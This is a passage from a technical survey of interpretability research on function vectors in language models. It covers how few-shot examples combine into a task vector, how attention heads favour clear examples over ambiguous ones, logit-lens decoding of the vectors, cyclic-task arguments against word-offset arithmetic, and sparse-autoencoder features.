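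High accuracy after injection shows that later layers can use the injected outputs. It doesn't show which ranking has found where the model represents the task, because a model may respond to many vectors that it doesn't normally produce. For example, the vectors trained by Yang and colleagues work even though they don't come from any head's output.

Removing heads gives more direct evidence of what a model needs. Kahardipraja and colleagues removed heads that they had found by relevance in Llama 3.1 (8B) and tested the model on questions it had to answer either from a supplied text or from memory. Removing the top 20 heads of the kind being tested lowered performance by 14% to 64%, depending on the test, while removing random heads had almost no effect. Relevance can therefore identify heads that a model depends on, at least for answering questions. A similar experiment for function vectors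 would remove the AIE heads, the relevance heads and the mean-field heads in turn and test the model on the same few-shot prompts each time, although backup heads could partly compensate for the loss.

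## How the examples in one prompt combine into a vector

Todd and colleagues build a function vector by averaging head outputs over about 100 prompts. When the model runs on a single antonym prompt, the same heads can draw only on the examples in that prompt. The average can't be used to determine how much each example contributes, or whether the contributions simply add together.

Part of the answer follows from the arithmetic of attention. A head's output at the last token is a weighted average over positions, so one can separate what comes from the examples from everything else. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, write the split as

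$$u = w\,u' + b$$

Here $u$ is the head's output, $b$ is the examples' contribution to that output, $w$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to other positions, and $u'$ is what the head would output if it attended only to those positions. If a head places 80% of its attention on the examples, its output is $b$ plus a fifth of $u'$.

The equation is exact for every head and prompt, but it does not explain how $b$ arises. Earlier examples may already have changed the head's input at the position of a later one, and the attention weights depend on the whole prompt.

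### First context, then aggregation

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested whether Gemma 2 (2B) processes each example separately. Their method intervenes on the vectors from which a head computes attention. A position receives more attention when its key vector better matches the query vector of the position gathering information. This query vector is unrelated to the query at the end of the prompt. The vectors the head averages are called value vectors.

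In the simplest arrangement they tried, each example's output could draw on its own input, and the last token could draw on the outputs and the final query. For every other link between positions, they substituted keys and values from a prompt with the same layout but random words. If each example produced its task signal alone, accuracy should have survived. These are the results with ten examples, in per cent:

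| Task | Intact model | Separate examples | Links between neighbouring examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tenses | 99 | 93 | 94 |
| Capital cities | 88 | 41 | 80 |
| Copying | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Capitalising | 99 | 55 | 94 |
| An athlete's sport | 91 | 80 | 87 |

Processing each example separately is nearly enough for copying and past tenses, but not for capital cities or capitalising. The links added between examples run from each input to the next input and from each output to the next output. They mainly carry information about the kind of word that belongs in that position, such as a country or a city, and sometimes about the task itself.

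Most of this exchange between examples happens in the lower half of the network. In the middle and upper layers, the last token gathers information from the examples' outputs. When Bakalova and colleagues ranked the heads for each task by Todd and colleagues' score, most of the top ten took part in this second stage. Function vector heads therefore collect signals that earlier layers have adjusted to the rest of the prompt.

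They collect information mostly about the task, not about particular words. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys and values at the outputs with those from other valid examples of the same task, accuracy did not suffer. Mismatched pairs such as "France → London" destroyed performance on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, naming an athlete's sport, the model kept more than 90% of its accuracy. A list of athletes and sports is apparently enough for that task, even if the pairs are wrong. This may help explain why Min and colleagues found models so tolerant of random labels.

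### A vector for each prompt and each example

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Entang Wang, Yiwei Wang, Bakalova and Hahn ask whether the collected signals add up. They drop the average over prompts and define a function vector for a single prompt $p$:

$$v(p) = \sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}} a(p)$$

As before, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of function vector heads and $a(p)$ is a head's output at the last token. To get the vector of the $i$-th example, $v_i(p)$, they run the same prompt but let the last token attend only to that example and the final query. They then look for weights that rebuild the full vector:

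$$v(p) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i(p)$$

The weights minimise the squared error over a whole batch of prompts, with a penalty on large weights. Suppose a prompt has two examples with vectors (2, 0) and (1, 2), and the fitted weights are 0.4 and 0.6. The rebuilt vector is (1.4, 1.2), which is close to a true vector of (1.5, 1.1). The weights are the same for every prompt, so a prompt's third example, for instance, always gets the same weight, whatever words it contains.

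Although attention is a weighted average, this does not guarantee that a weighted sum of the heads' outputs for separate examples will match their output for the full prompt. A single head's output would be exactly such a sum if all the attention weights were fixed and the heads ignored the final query. But the fit uses the same weights for every prompt, even though attention varies between prompts. It also allows only one weight per example, shared by all 20 heads, although different heads favour different examples. Finally, hiding nine examples from the last token in an early layer can change that token's query vector in later layers, which changes where the heads in those layers attend.

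The rebuilt vectors are still close to the true ones. Across ten tasks in Gemma 2 (2B), with three or five examples per prompt, the mean cosine similarity between the two was at least 0.925. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0.925 corresponds to an angle of about 22 degrees. The mean $R^2$ was at least 0.875, so on average the rebuilt vectors missed at most an eighth of the variation.

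Much of that match comes from what all prompts for a task have in common. When the four researchers rebuilt each prompt's vector from the example vectors of other prompts, the cosine was still often 0.80 to 0.85 and $R^2$ 0.70 to 0.80. Using the prompt's own example vectors therefore clearly improves a fit that is already good. Randomly rotating the example vectors, which keeps their lengths and the angles between them, brought the cosine close to zero.

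*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* tests whether the part that the fit misses matters by injecting the rebuilt vectors into zero-shot prompts. The conference slides report that the rebuilt vectors kept at least 97% of the true vectors' accuracy, while the paper says more cautiously that they kept "most" of the effect. The test used the best multiplier found for each vector, so errors in length would have little effect on accuracy, but errors in direction could still lower it.

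The rebuilt vector matched the true vector less closely with 20 examples, a setting tested on only two tasks and two models. Their cosine similarity ranged from 0.85 to 0.97, and the rebuilt vector reached 82% to 112% of the true vector's accuracy.

A "single-example vector" can contain information from more than one example. The other examples are hidden from the last token, but in the intact model later examples can still attend to earlier ones, so the fifth example's vector can include information from the first four. The researchers therefore repeated the fit after cutting all attention between examples, and it was about equally good.

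#### What each example adds

Addition tasks make the separate contributions easier to identify. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 (8B) prompts in which every output is the input plus a hidden number $k$ between 1 and 30. They traced the task mostly to three heads, whose summed outputs gave 79% accuracy on zero-shot prompts, compared with 87% for the model when given five examples.

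They then mixed the tasks within a prompt, so one pair might differ by 5 and the next by 2. In the mixed prompt they plotted, the signal that the strongest head took from each output best matched that example's own difference. The head therefore did not fix a single value of $k$ before collecting the signals.

The contributions are not independent, however. In prompts where all examples share the same $k$, Hu and colleagues found that the strengths of the signals from different examples are mostly negatively correlated. When one is too weak, another tends to be stronger. If $n$ signals each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their mean is

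$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

With five examples and an illustrative correlation of −0.1, the variance is 40% lower than for independent signals. Hu and colleagues interpret the pattern as self-correction, with later examples compensating for errors in earlier ones. They support this with a correlation, but not with an experiment that introduces an error and checks whether later signals change in response. Either way, the total can still be a sum, but its terms depend on each other.

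### Ambiguous examples

In an ordinary prompt every example shows the task about equally well, so the heads have little reason to prefer one. To see whether they can select, the four researchers mixed in examples that fit more than one task. A five-example prompt for past tenses could read:

> let → let, make → made, put → put, buy → bought, set → set, swim →

The correct answer is "swam", but "let", "put" and "set" are the same in the past tense, so those three examples fit copying just as well. Only "made" and "bought" rule out copying. Similar prompts include "menu → menu" for English to French and "Jupiter → Jupiter" for capitalising.

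Bakalova and colleagues had already found that prompts with ambiguous examples depend heavily on attention between examples. When seven of ten past-tense examples were ambiguous, the intact model still answered 95% correctly. With the examples processed separately, accuracy fell from 93% on ordinary prompts to 56% on the ambiguous ones, and in most of its errors the model copied the query.

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* traces much of this to the attention of the function vector heads. Even without attention between examples, the heads attend more to clear examples than to ambiguous ones. The researchers changed this pattern by swapping key vectors while keeping the last token's query vector fixed. When they gave ambiguous examples the keys of clear examples from other prompts, the difference disappeared and attention depended mostly on position, with later examples getting more. Giving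 clear examples the keys of ambiguous ones had a similar effect. An example's key must therefore already reflect whether its input and output identify the task, which is possible because the tokens within an example can still attend to each other.

The preference for clear examples is much stronger when examples can attend to each other. In past-tense prompts with three clear examples and seven ambiguous ones, Gemma 2 (2B) gave the clear examples 32% of its attention when examples could not attend to each other, and 61% in the intact model. The first clear example gained the most, rising from 9% to 27%, and no ambiguous example received more than 6% in the intact model.

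The fitted weights shift in the same direction. For five-example past-tense prompts with clear examples in second and fourth place, they were:

| | 1st | 2nd (clear) | 3rd | 4th (clear) | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention between examples | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Intact model | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

Without context the last example has the largest weight, although it is ambiguous. In the intact model it contributes almost nothing.

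In ordinary prompts, context instead mostly removes the bias towards recent examples. With ten examples in the capital-city task, the average position of the attention moved from 5.98 to 5.44, and an even spread would give 5.5.

These results differ from a common theoretical account of few-shot learning, in which a model attends to the examples whose inputs most resemble the query. For the five tasks in Gemma 2 (2B), Bakalova and colleagues replaced the last token's query vectors, or the keys at the outputs, with those from other prompts for the same task. Accuracy changed by at most four percentage points, so resemblance to the query seems to matter little. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* also proves that, in a simplified one-layer model that has to distinguish two tasks, the best solution gives ambiguous examples no attention whenever a clear one is present. Gemma also attends more to clear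 examples, but the seven ambiguous ones together still received 34% of the attention.

### Where heads attend and what they take

Attention between examples could improve a function vector by changing the query and key vectors, which determine where the heads attend, or the value vectors, which determine what the heads take from each position. To separate these effects, the researchers recorded all three kinds of vector in the intact model and in the version without attention between examples, then combined vectors from the two versions.

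Let $F(QK, V)$ be the accuracy that a function vector achieves when injected into zero-shot prompts. $QK$ is 1 if the queries and keys come from the intact model and 0 if they come from the restricted one, and $V$ is defined the same way for the values. The total gain from context is $F(1,1)-F(0,0)$.

The effect of changing the queries and keys may depend on which values are in place. The researchers therefore measured it both ways and took the mean, a method known as the Shapley value:

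$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac12\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big]$$

$$\phi_{V} = \tfrac12\big[F(0,1)-F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1)-F(1,0)\big]$$

Suppose accuracy is 30% with neither change, 50% with new queries and keys, 36% with new values, and 52% with both. Then $\phi_{QK}$ is the mean of 20 and 16 points, which is 18, and $\phi_V$ is the mean of 6 and 2, which is 4. The two always add up to the total gain, here 22 points.

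The researchers ran the test on ambiguous prompts in 180 settings, covering six models, five tasks, three prompt lengths and two placements of the clear examples. The queries and keys contributed at least 5 percentage points of accuracy in 146 settings, and the values did so in 56. Only 3 settings had a gain that large from the values but not from the queries and keys. New values sometimes lowered accuracy. Most of the reliable gain therefore comes from redirecting attention.

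On ordinary prompts, neither contribution reached 5 points in 48 of 90 settings. The earlier experiment found a larger effect, with accuracy for capital cities falling from 88% to 41% when the model had to process examples separately, but it scored answers to the few-shot prompt itself, where the final query also benefits from the inputs before it. With three examples, Bakalova and colleagues' reduced model got 79% of capitals right. Accuracy fell to 58% when the nature of the earlier inputs was hidden from the query, and to 70% when it was hidden from the examples. A function vector goes into a new prompt with a new query, so its score will mostly not reflect the loss from hiding this information from the original query.

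The last token's query vector also depends on the prompt. To test which part of the prompt matters, the researchers computed the vector from a prompt with either unrelated examples or a different final query, and left everything else unchanged. On most ambiguous tasks, using unrelated examples made the heads favour the wrong examples, while using a different final query mainly reduced their overall attention to the examples. In one case, the resulting function vector's accuracy fell from 52% to 19% with unrelated examples and to 39% with a different final query. Replacing the examples changes many more tokens, which could explain part of the difference but cannot explain all of it, because the final query mattered more on the capitalisation task.

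The examples that produce the query vector don't have to show the exact task. In exploratory tests, examples that merely repeated each input or each output often worked about as well as the correct pairs. The query vector may need only a rough indication of the subject, and the keys may distinguish clear examples from ambiguous ones.

### Beyond the sum

These results come from short mappings from one word or name to another, scored on the next token, in six open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Additivity describes only the vector that the selected heads produce. Later layers transform that vector non-linearly, and *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* explicitly leaves open whether the examples' signals interact or compete in those layers.

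Adding examples together can also lose information that a later layer would need. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes that an injected task vector works like a single example blended from the real ones. In a simplified transformer with linear attention, separate examples $(x_i, y_i)$ give the model an estimate of the mapping from inputs to outputs, which up to scale is

$$W' = \sum_i y_i x_i^\top$$

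The model predicts $W'x$ for a new input $x$, where $W'$ is a matrix built from the examples. Suppose the task is to return the input unchanged and the examples are (1, 0) → (1, 0) and (0, 1) → (0, 1). If the examples are kept separate, $W'$ is the identity matrix, which solves the task. Adding them together first gives (1, 1) → (1, 1), and the model then returns (1, 1) for either input, because the sum doesn't preserve which output belonged to which input.

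The paper reports that task vectors in practical language models also fail on tasks designed so that no single blended example can solve them. They still work for antonyms and capital cities, presumably because the vector only has to select a mapping that the model learned in training.

Xiong and colleagues find that fixed vectors are also inadequate for tasks that require several steps of reasoning, such as mathematical word problems. In terms of their equation, a function vector adds something like $b$ but does not scale down the head's other output by $w$. Their method does both, and beat function vectors on nearly every combination of task and model they tried. But it also intervenes at every layer and at many token positions, and continues to do so while the model writes its answer, so the missing scaling may account for only part of the difference.

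## What decoding the vector into words shows

Decoding a function vector means passing it through the output layer to get $D(v_t)$, a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers call this technique the logit lens when they apply it to hidden states from the middle of the network.

In normal use, a function vector injected at layer 9 of GPT-J passes through many more layers before the output layer. The decoded words therefore show what the vector would promote if those layers left it unchanged.

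### The top tokens for each task

Todd and colleagues decoded their GPT-J vectors and listed the five most probable tokens for each task. These are some of the results:

| Task | Top five tokens |
|---|---|
| Capital cities | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid |
| Past tenses | received, changed, killed, answered, Changed |
| Plurals | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones |
| Capitalising | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter, Actor, Container |
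| Antonyms | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy |
| English to French | (symbol), masc, (symbol), embr, è |
| An athlete's sport | basketball, football, soccer, baseball, tennis |
| Sentiment | positive, negative, positive, negative, neutral |
| Synonyms | edible, adjective, noun, slang, caster |

Most vectors decode to words that could be answers. The antonym vector instead gives words about reversal or opposition, and the French vector gives two garbled symbols and fragments such as "è". The German and Spanish vectors also have "è" and both symbols in their top five, so decoding hardly distinguishes the three languages. Yet the French and Spanish vectors make GPT-J write in French and Spanish, respectively.

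Readable tokens don't reliably indicate that a vector works. The sentiment and sport vectors decode almost perfectly into the possible answers, but they belong to two of the four tasks where injection has little effect at any layer. The French vector is far more effective, even though the tokens it decodes into are unreadable.

The answer words may be partly a by-product of how the vector is built. The selected heads attend mainly to the example outputs, and the method averages these heads' activations over many prompts for the task. Averaging preserves whatever the outputs have in common, such as being cities or past-tense verbs, whether or not later layers use it.

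Nadaf found almost nothing readable in vectors from newer models. On average, between 0.3% and 3.5% of a vector's top 50 tokens matched any correct answer for the task, depending on the model. Even vectors that achieved over 90% accuracy on past tenses or plurals decoded to tokens such as "deo", "aber" and "oman".

One possible reason is that the middle layers encode words differently from the last layer. To correct for this, Nadaf fitted a scaling factor and an offset for each dimension at each layer to bring that layer's states closer to those of the last layer. The average share of correct answers rose only from 1.8% to 2.3%.

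Nadaf presents this as an extension of the GPT-J result, but the results differ, since GPT-J's vectors for past tenses and plurals are easy to read. The count is strict and treats any past-tense verb outside the task's 90 answers as a miss. Nadaf's vectors are also differences between few-shot and zero-shot states, and the zero-shot prompts already name the task, so the subtraction may remove vocabulary that both kinds of prompt elicit.

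### Rebuilding a vector from its words

If a function vector works by promoting certain words, another vector that promotes the same words should work too. Todd and colleagues tested this by constructing new vectors to match the decoded distribution. Let $Q_{tk}$ be the distribution $D(v_t)$ restricted to its $k$ most probable tokens, with their probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. They searched for the vector whose decoding best matches it:

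$$\hat v_{tk} = \arg\min_{v}\Big(-\sum_{w} Q_{tk}(w)\,\log D(v)[w]\Big)$$

They did this for the top 100 tokens and for the whole vocabulary, then injected the new vectors into zero-shot prompts. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Task | Original vector | Top 100 tokens matched | All tokens matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| Capitalising | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Capital cities | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
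| English to French | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Past tenses | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Plurals | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

GPT-J averages 5.5% on these tasks without any vector, so matching the top 100 tokens has essentially no effect on four of the six. The optimisation itself succeeded, since the new vectors reproduce their target distributions almost exactly. This is strong evidence that matching the top words is not enough to make a vector work. Matching 100 probabilities leaves most of the 4,096 dimensions free, and the optimisation did not constrain those to match the original vector.

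Capital cities may do better because the set of answers is small. A hundred likely tokens could include the beginnings of many capitals, but no list of 100 words covers much of the range of possible answers to an antonym task.

#### What the full distribution leaves out

Todd and colleagues also take the results in the last column as evidence that the vector carries information beyond the words it decodes to. That inference is much weaker, because the full distribution over the vocabulary almost determines the vector.

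The difference between the log probabilities of any two tokens $y$ and $w$ is $\bar v\cdot(u_y-u_w)$, where $\bar v$ is the rescaled vector and $u_y$ and $u_w$ are the tokens' unembedding vectors. (This leaves out each token's fixed bias, which doesn't affect the argument.) Each pair of tokens therefore gives a linear equation for $\bar v$. GPT-J has about 50,000 tokens and $\bar v$ has only 4,096 unknown components, so the equations determine $\bar v$ uniquely unless some direction is orthogonal to every difference $u_y-u_w$.

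Rescaling discards the length of the vector, so $D(v)$ and $D(2v)$ are the same. It also discards any constant added to all the dimensions, but later layers do too. A perfect reconstruction would therefore differ from the original only in length. Length matters for injection because a vector that is too short has little effect on the residual stream, and one that is too long overwhelms the information about the query. The formula for $\hat v_{tk}$ does not favor the right length.

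The match is also slightly imperfect. Todd and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, and found values between 0.0019 and 0.0145 for the full vocabulary. These are small, but the measure gives very little weight to improbable tokens. If thousands of rare tokens shared 1% of the probability, and the reconstruction made half of them 2.7 times too likely and the other half 2.7 times too unlikely, the divergence would be only about 0.005. Such errors could change the vector in directions that affect the middle layers.

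The divergence does not predict the loss of accuracy. The capital-cities task has the lowest divergence of the six, 0.0019, but its reconstruction keeps only about a third of the original accuracy. The French task has a divergence of 0.0056, and its reconstruction keeps 94%.

The capital-cities task is also the only one on which matching all the tokens works worse than matching 100 of them. Accuracy drops from 58.1% to 29.0%, which would be unexpected if missing information were what limited the reconstructions. Part of the gap may be chance, since the standard deviations over five random seeds are 18.5 and 15.1 points. A difference in length could explain the rest.

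A simple check would be to rescale each reconstruction to the original vector's length and repeat the injection. If accuracy returned to the original level, the full distribution would contain everything in the vector except its length. The drop with the top 100 tokens is harder to attribute to length, because the same procedure gave 39.6% for antonyms with all the tokens, so it can produce a usable length.

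### Which words gain after injection

Decoding also fails to predict which words become more likely when the vector is used. Todd and colleagues found that with the query "South Africa", the capital-city vector raised the log probability of the first token of "Pretoria" by 4.7. The log probabilities of the five cities the vector decodes to rose far less: London 1.3, Moscow 1.1, Paris 1.0, Bangkok 0.3 and Madrid 0.2.

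The contrast is sharper for antonyms. With the query "static", the words that gained most were "evolving" (4.0), "flexible" (3.8), "polymorph" (3.7) and "dynamic" (3.7). A gain of 4.0 made "evolving" about 55 times as likely. The most probable token in the decoding, "lesser", fell by 0.3, and the second most probable, "counterpart", rose by 0.4.

Injecting the French vector for the query "wolf" raised "ours" (French for "bear") by 6.2, almost as much as the start of the correct answer, "loup". It lowered the garbled symbol at the top of the vector's decoding by 1.4. So injecting the vector favours French words, including names of animals related to the query, even though the decoding contains no recognisable French.

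These results come from a few chosen queries, not an average over the dataset, but they agree with the reconstruction test. The small gains for London and Paris may come from the vector directly promoting city names, but most of the effect must arise in later layers, as the drop in accuracy after late injection also suggests.

#### Looking for the answer in later layers

Nadaf decoded the residual stream layer by layer after injection to see where the answer emerges, and found large differences between models. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, a vector for naming an object's colour raised the share of prompts with the right answer among the ten most probable tokens from 1.2% to 91.8%. In the Llama 3.1 base model, the share for capital cities did not exceed 7.8% at any layer, although the vector produced the right capital in up to 88% of cases.

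Nadaf suggests that vectors in Mistral write the answer into the residual stream in readable form, while those in Llama and Gemma redirect attention or feed-forward computations without leaving a readable trace.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that the two tests are scored differently. Steering succeeds if the answer appears anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while decoding succeeds only if the answer's first token is among the top ten for the next position. At the last layer, decoding gives the model's own next-token prediction, so if the model names the capital immediately, the capital's first token must be among the top tokens there.

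Nadaf's readings without injection include the last layer. If the readings after injection do too, Llama must usually begin its output with something other than the capital and name the capital a few tokens later. Decoding the states at those later positions would show whether the answer is really unreadable.

Nadaf also trained small neural networks to predict the answer from hidden states on prompts without an injected vector. In 10 of the 72 combinations of model and task, steering worked but the logit lens found the answer in at most 10% of cases at any layer. In five of those 10, the trained networks recovered some information about the answer. A hidden state can therefore contain information about the answer even when the output layer cannot decode it there.

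### Why a fixed offset cannot give antonyms

Vectors that represent relations between words are older than transformers. In word2vec, an early method for turning words into vectors, subtracting "man" from "woman" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "king" from "queen", so adding that difference to "king" gives a vector near "queen". A function vector might work the same way, so that adding an "antonym" vector to any word's vector would give a vector near that of its opposite.

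Todd and colleagues use cyclic tasks, such as giving antonyms, to argue against the idea that a function vector is a fixed step from one word's vector to another's. If adding the same vector $a$ led from "big" to "small" and from "small" back to "big", $a$ would have to be zero, and the two words would have the same vector. But one function vector makes GPT-J give antonyms in both directions, so it does not act as such a step.

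No single offset $a$ can turn "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", even if the nearest word counts as the answer, as it normally does in word arithmetic. Let $d = e(\text{small}) - e(\text{big})$. For "big" plus $a$ to land nearer to "small" than to "big", $a\cdot d$ must be greater than $|d|^2/2$, but for "small" plus $a$ to land nearer to "big" than to "small", $a\cdot d$ must be less than $-|d|^2/2$.

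An accuracy of 48.2% does not establish that one vector works in both directions, because a vector that worked in only one direction could still answer up to half of the queries if the data contained every pair in both orders. Individual outputs are more convincing. In prompts written as ordinary sentences, the same vector leads GPT-J from "improvement" to "deterioration" and from "injure" to "heal". A vector that only made words more negative, or only made them more positive, could not do both.

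#### Next and previous items

The argument for antonyms has a gap. Tests of word arithmetic usually exclude the query from the possible answers. If a model never repeated the query, adding a very small vector could be enough to swap "big" and "small", because opposites tend to appear in similar contexts and so have similar vectors. GPT-J often repeats the query on zero-shot prompts, and the antonym vector might do little more than prevent this.

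The vectors for the next and the previous item in a sequence close this loophole. Both have to prevent repetition, but they lead to different answers: after "Sunday", one gives "Monday" and the other "Saturday". The mathematics is stricter here too. Let $x_1,\dots,x_7$ be the vectors of the seven days, with $x_8 = x_1$ and $x_0 = x_7$. A step $a$ that always favours the next day over the previous one must satisfy, for every $i$,

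$$|x_i + a - x_{i+1}|^2 < |x_i + a - x_{i-1}|^2$$

Expanding both sides and adding the seven inequalities gives a contradiction. The seven steps from one day to the next return to the start, so they sum to zero and every term containing $a$ cancels. Each side is then the sum of the squared distances between neighbouring days, so the inequality would require this sum to be smaller than itself. The contradiction arises however the days are arranged, even if the query itself is excluded as an answer.

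Numbers do not form a cycle, so a fixed step could lead from "six" to "seven" to "eight". The important cases are sequences that wrap around, and GPT-J's vectors produce the correct item in both directions, including "December" as the item before "January". Todd and colleagues found that both vectors also raised accuracy well above the zero-shot level in GPT-J and all three sizes of Llama 2.

The same reasoning applies if the arithmetic uses only part of the model's representation. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) points out that a hidden state for "boat" includes its spelling, rhymes and grammatical number as well as its meaning, and argues that word2vec-style arithmetic works only within the subspace that encodes meaning. This could explain why some offsets fail when applied to the whole state, but it does not allow a single offset to represent a cycle. If adding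 the same vector led from "big" to "small" and from "small" back to "big" in any subspace, the two words would need to have the same representation there.

#### Two-way tasks on which task vectors fail

Such vectors work on antonyms but may not handle every two-way mapping. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* tested tasks that combine a mapping with its reverse, such as turning lowercase letters into capitals and capitals into lowercase. The tests used Llama (7B) and task vectors in the style of Hendel and colleagues, which replace the whole hidden state.

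With a separate vector for each direction, the model correctly capitalised 91% of lowercase letters and lowercased 99% of capitals. With one vector for both directions, accuracy was 55%, close to guessing, compared with 100% for ordinary few-shot prompts. The model found the right letter but did not reliably choose the right case. For translating words between English and French in both directions, accuracy was 35% with the vector and 54% with few-shot prompts.

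Antonyms were an exception, at 73% compared with 83%. The paper explains this with its theory that a task vector acts like a single blended example. In the simplified model, one example can swap two different words only if their vectors are exact opposites, and the paper treats antonyms this way. That is questionable for whole word vectors, since "big" and "small" are both adjectives about size and presumably share many features.

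Another possibility is that "opposite" is a single relation that the model learned in training, whereas swapping case requires choosing between two operations based on the input. "Next item" and "previous item" in a sequence would also count as single relations. On this view, the vector can select a relation that goes both ways but cannot easily specify a choice between two.

### Word arithmetic in late layers

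Transformers use fixed offsets in some places. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, decoded the residual stream of GPT2-Medium at each of its 24 layers. They gave the model one example of a country and its capital, then asked for the capital of Poland. At layers 15 to 18 the most probable token was "Poland", and from layer 19 it was "Warsaw".

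The feed-forward network at layer 19 made the switch from country to capital by adding a vector to the residual stream. To test whether that vector depends on Poland, researchers saved it and ran the model on prompts unrelated to capitals, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model would normally continue with "China". When they replaced the outputs of the feed-forward networks in the last layers with the saved vector, "Beijing" became the most probable token.

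Across all the countries, the correct capital became the top token in 21.3% of cases, and its typical rank improved from about tenth to third. A vector for capitalising words succeeded in 53.5% of cases, and one for past tenses in 7.8%. Each vector comes from a single prompt, which makes its success on other words more notable.

They also behave as offsets should. Adding the capitalising vector turns a small initial letter into a capital, and subtracting it turns a capital into a small letter, as the argument from cycles requires. Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only in relations that pair each input with its own output. They found no sign of it in relations where many inputs share an answer, such as countries and their languages.

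Function vectors work best in early and middle layers, where these offsets have little effect, and fail in late layers, where the offsets work. Todd and colleagues take this as further evidence that the two are different, but function vectors and offsets may still be parts of one process. An early function vector could trigger the task of finding a capital, and a late feed-forward network could then add the offset that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". This would fit the non-linear step that function vectors seem to need, because the feed-forward network has to select which offset to add.

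Neither group tested this combination, and it cannot be the whole explanation, because a late offset could not produce antonyms in both directions. In GPT-J, the model in which function vectors are best understood, the late offsets worked well for capitalising words but only weakly for naming capital cities and forming past tenses. One could test the combination by injecting a function vector into GPT-J and checking whether the late feed-forward networks then add the same offset for every country.

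### Adding and subtracting tasks

Although function vectors are not offsets between words, one can do similar arithmetic with the tasks themselves. Todd and colleagues used lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". Copying the first item gives "Italy", naming the first item's capital gives "Rome", and copying the last item gives "France". From the vectors for these three tasks they built one for a fourth, naming the capital of the last item:

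$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

Subtracting the vector for copying the first item should leave only the change from copying a country to naming its capital. The sum should then apply that change to the last item, giving "Paris".

In GPT-J this composed vector reached 60% accuracy on zero-shot prompts. A function vector extracted directly from examples of the fourth task reached 15%, and ordinary ten-shot prompts reached 32%. The composed vector did better than the direct one on seven of eight such tasks, though both did poorly on some of them, such as giving the antonym of the last item, where the composed vector scored 7% and the direct one 2%. The direct vector did better only at translating the last item into French, scoring 16% to the composed vector's 6%.

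The advantage of composition for capitals does not extend to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, where the composed vector scored 37% and the direct one 73%. Where composition works, it suggests that a function vector has partly separate components for choosing an item and for transforming it, a division that the decoded tokens don't show.

### Splitting the vector into features

Researchers can interpret a vector without using the output vocabulary by using a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They interpret each direction, called a feature, from the texts in which it is most active, so a feature can have a recognisable meaning even if it decodes to no sensible word.

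Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, applied this to vectors for many of Todd and colleagues' tasks, mainly in Gemma 1 (2B). Their vectors are averages of the residual stream at the arrow between input and output, rather than sums of head outputs. Passing such a vector directly through the autoencoder activated more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the reconstructed vector had a noticeably weaker effect. They attribute these problems partly to the averaging, since the autoencoder was trained on individual states and an average does not resemble any of them.

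They therefore adjusted the features' weights until the rebuilt vector performed the task. If $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\theta_i$ its weight, the rebuilt vector and the quantity to minimise are

$$v_\theta = \sum_i \theta_i d_i, \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\sum_i|\theta_i|$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}$, is small when the model gives correct answers on zero-shot prompts with $v_\theta$ injected. The second term penalises large weights and drives most of them to zero. This penalty removed 50% to 80% of the active features without weakening the vector's effect.

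Kharlapenko and colleagues call some of the remaining features task-execution features. In ordinary text, these become active just before a task is completed. The antonym feature responds to "and" in phrases such as "hot and cold", before the second word appears. Its strongest examples also include "both local and remote" and "the tropical and temperate". A feature for translating into English is active where a foreign phrase precedes its English meaning, as in "joie de vivre (joy of life".

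These texts are much more informative than a list like "lesser, counterpart, wrong". They suggest that few-shot prompts activate a state that the model also uses in ordinary prose to represent "an opposite comes next". On few-shot prompts, 90% of the features' total activity was at the arrows, just before the model gives its output.

Injecting single features confirmed that they affect behaviour. Most features improved only one task, but related tasks shared some features. The translation tasks shared a general translation feature and needed another to specify the language. A similar shared component could explain why GPT-J's vectors for French, German and Spanish decode to nearly the same symbols, if that component dominates the decoding.

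The method also found task-detection features, which become active once a task has been completed. On few-shot prompts, 97% of their activity was on the outputs of the examples, which is where function vector heads attend. When Kharlapenko and colleagues removed these features, the corresponding execution features became much less active for most tasks. The detection features worked best at layer 11 and the execution features at layer 12, so the detection features could provide input to the execution features.

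The adjustment makes it unclear how well the features describe the original vector. It favors whatever helps the model answer correctly, so it may strengthen a useful feature that contributed little to the average, just as training can produce an effective vector that no head outputs. This objection applies less to the detection experiment, because that experiment measures how the execution features respond when the model processes real examples.

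## How far the vector depends on the format of the prompt

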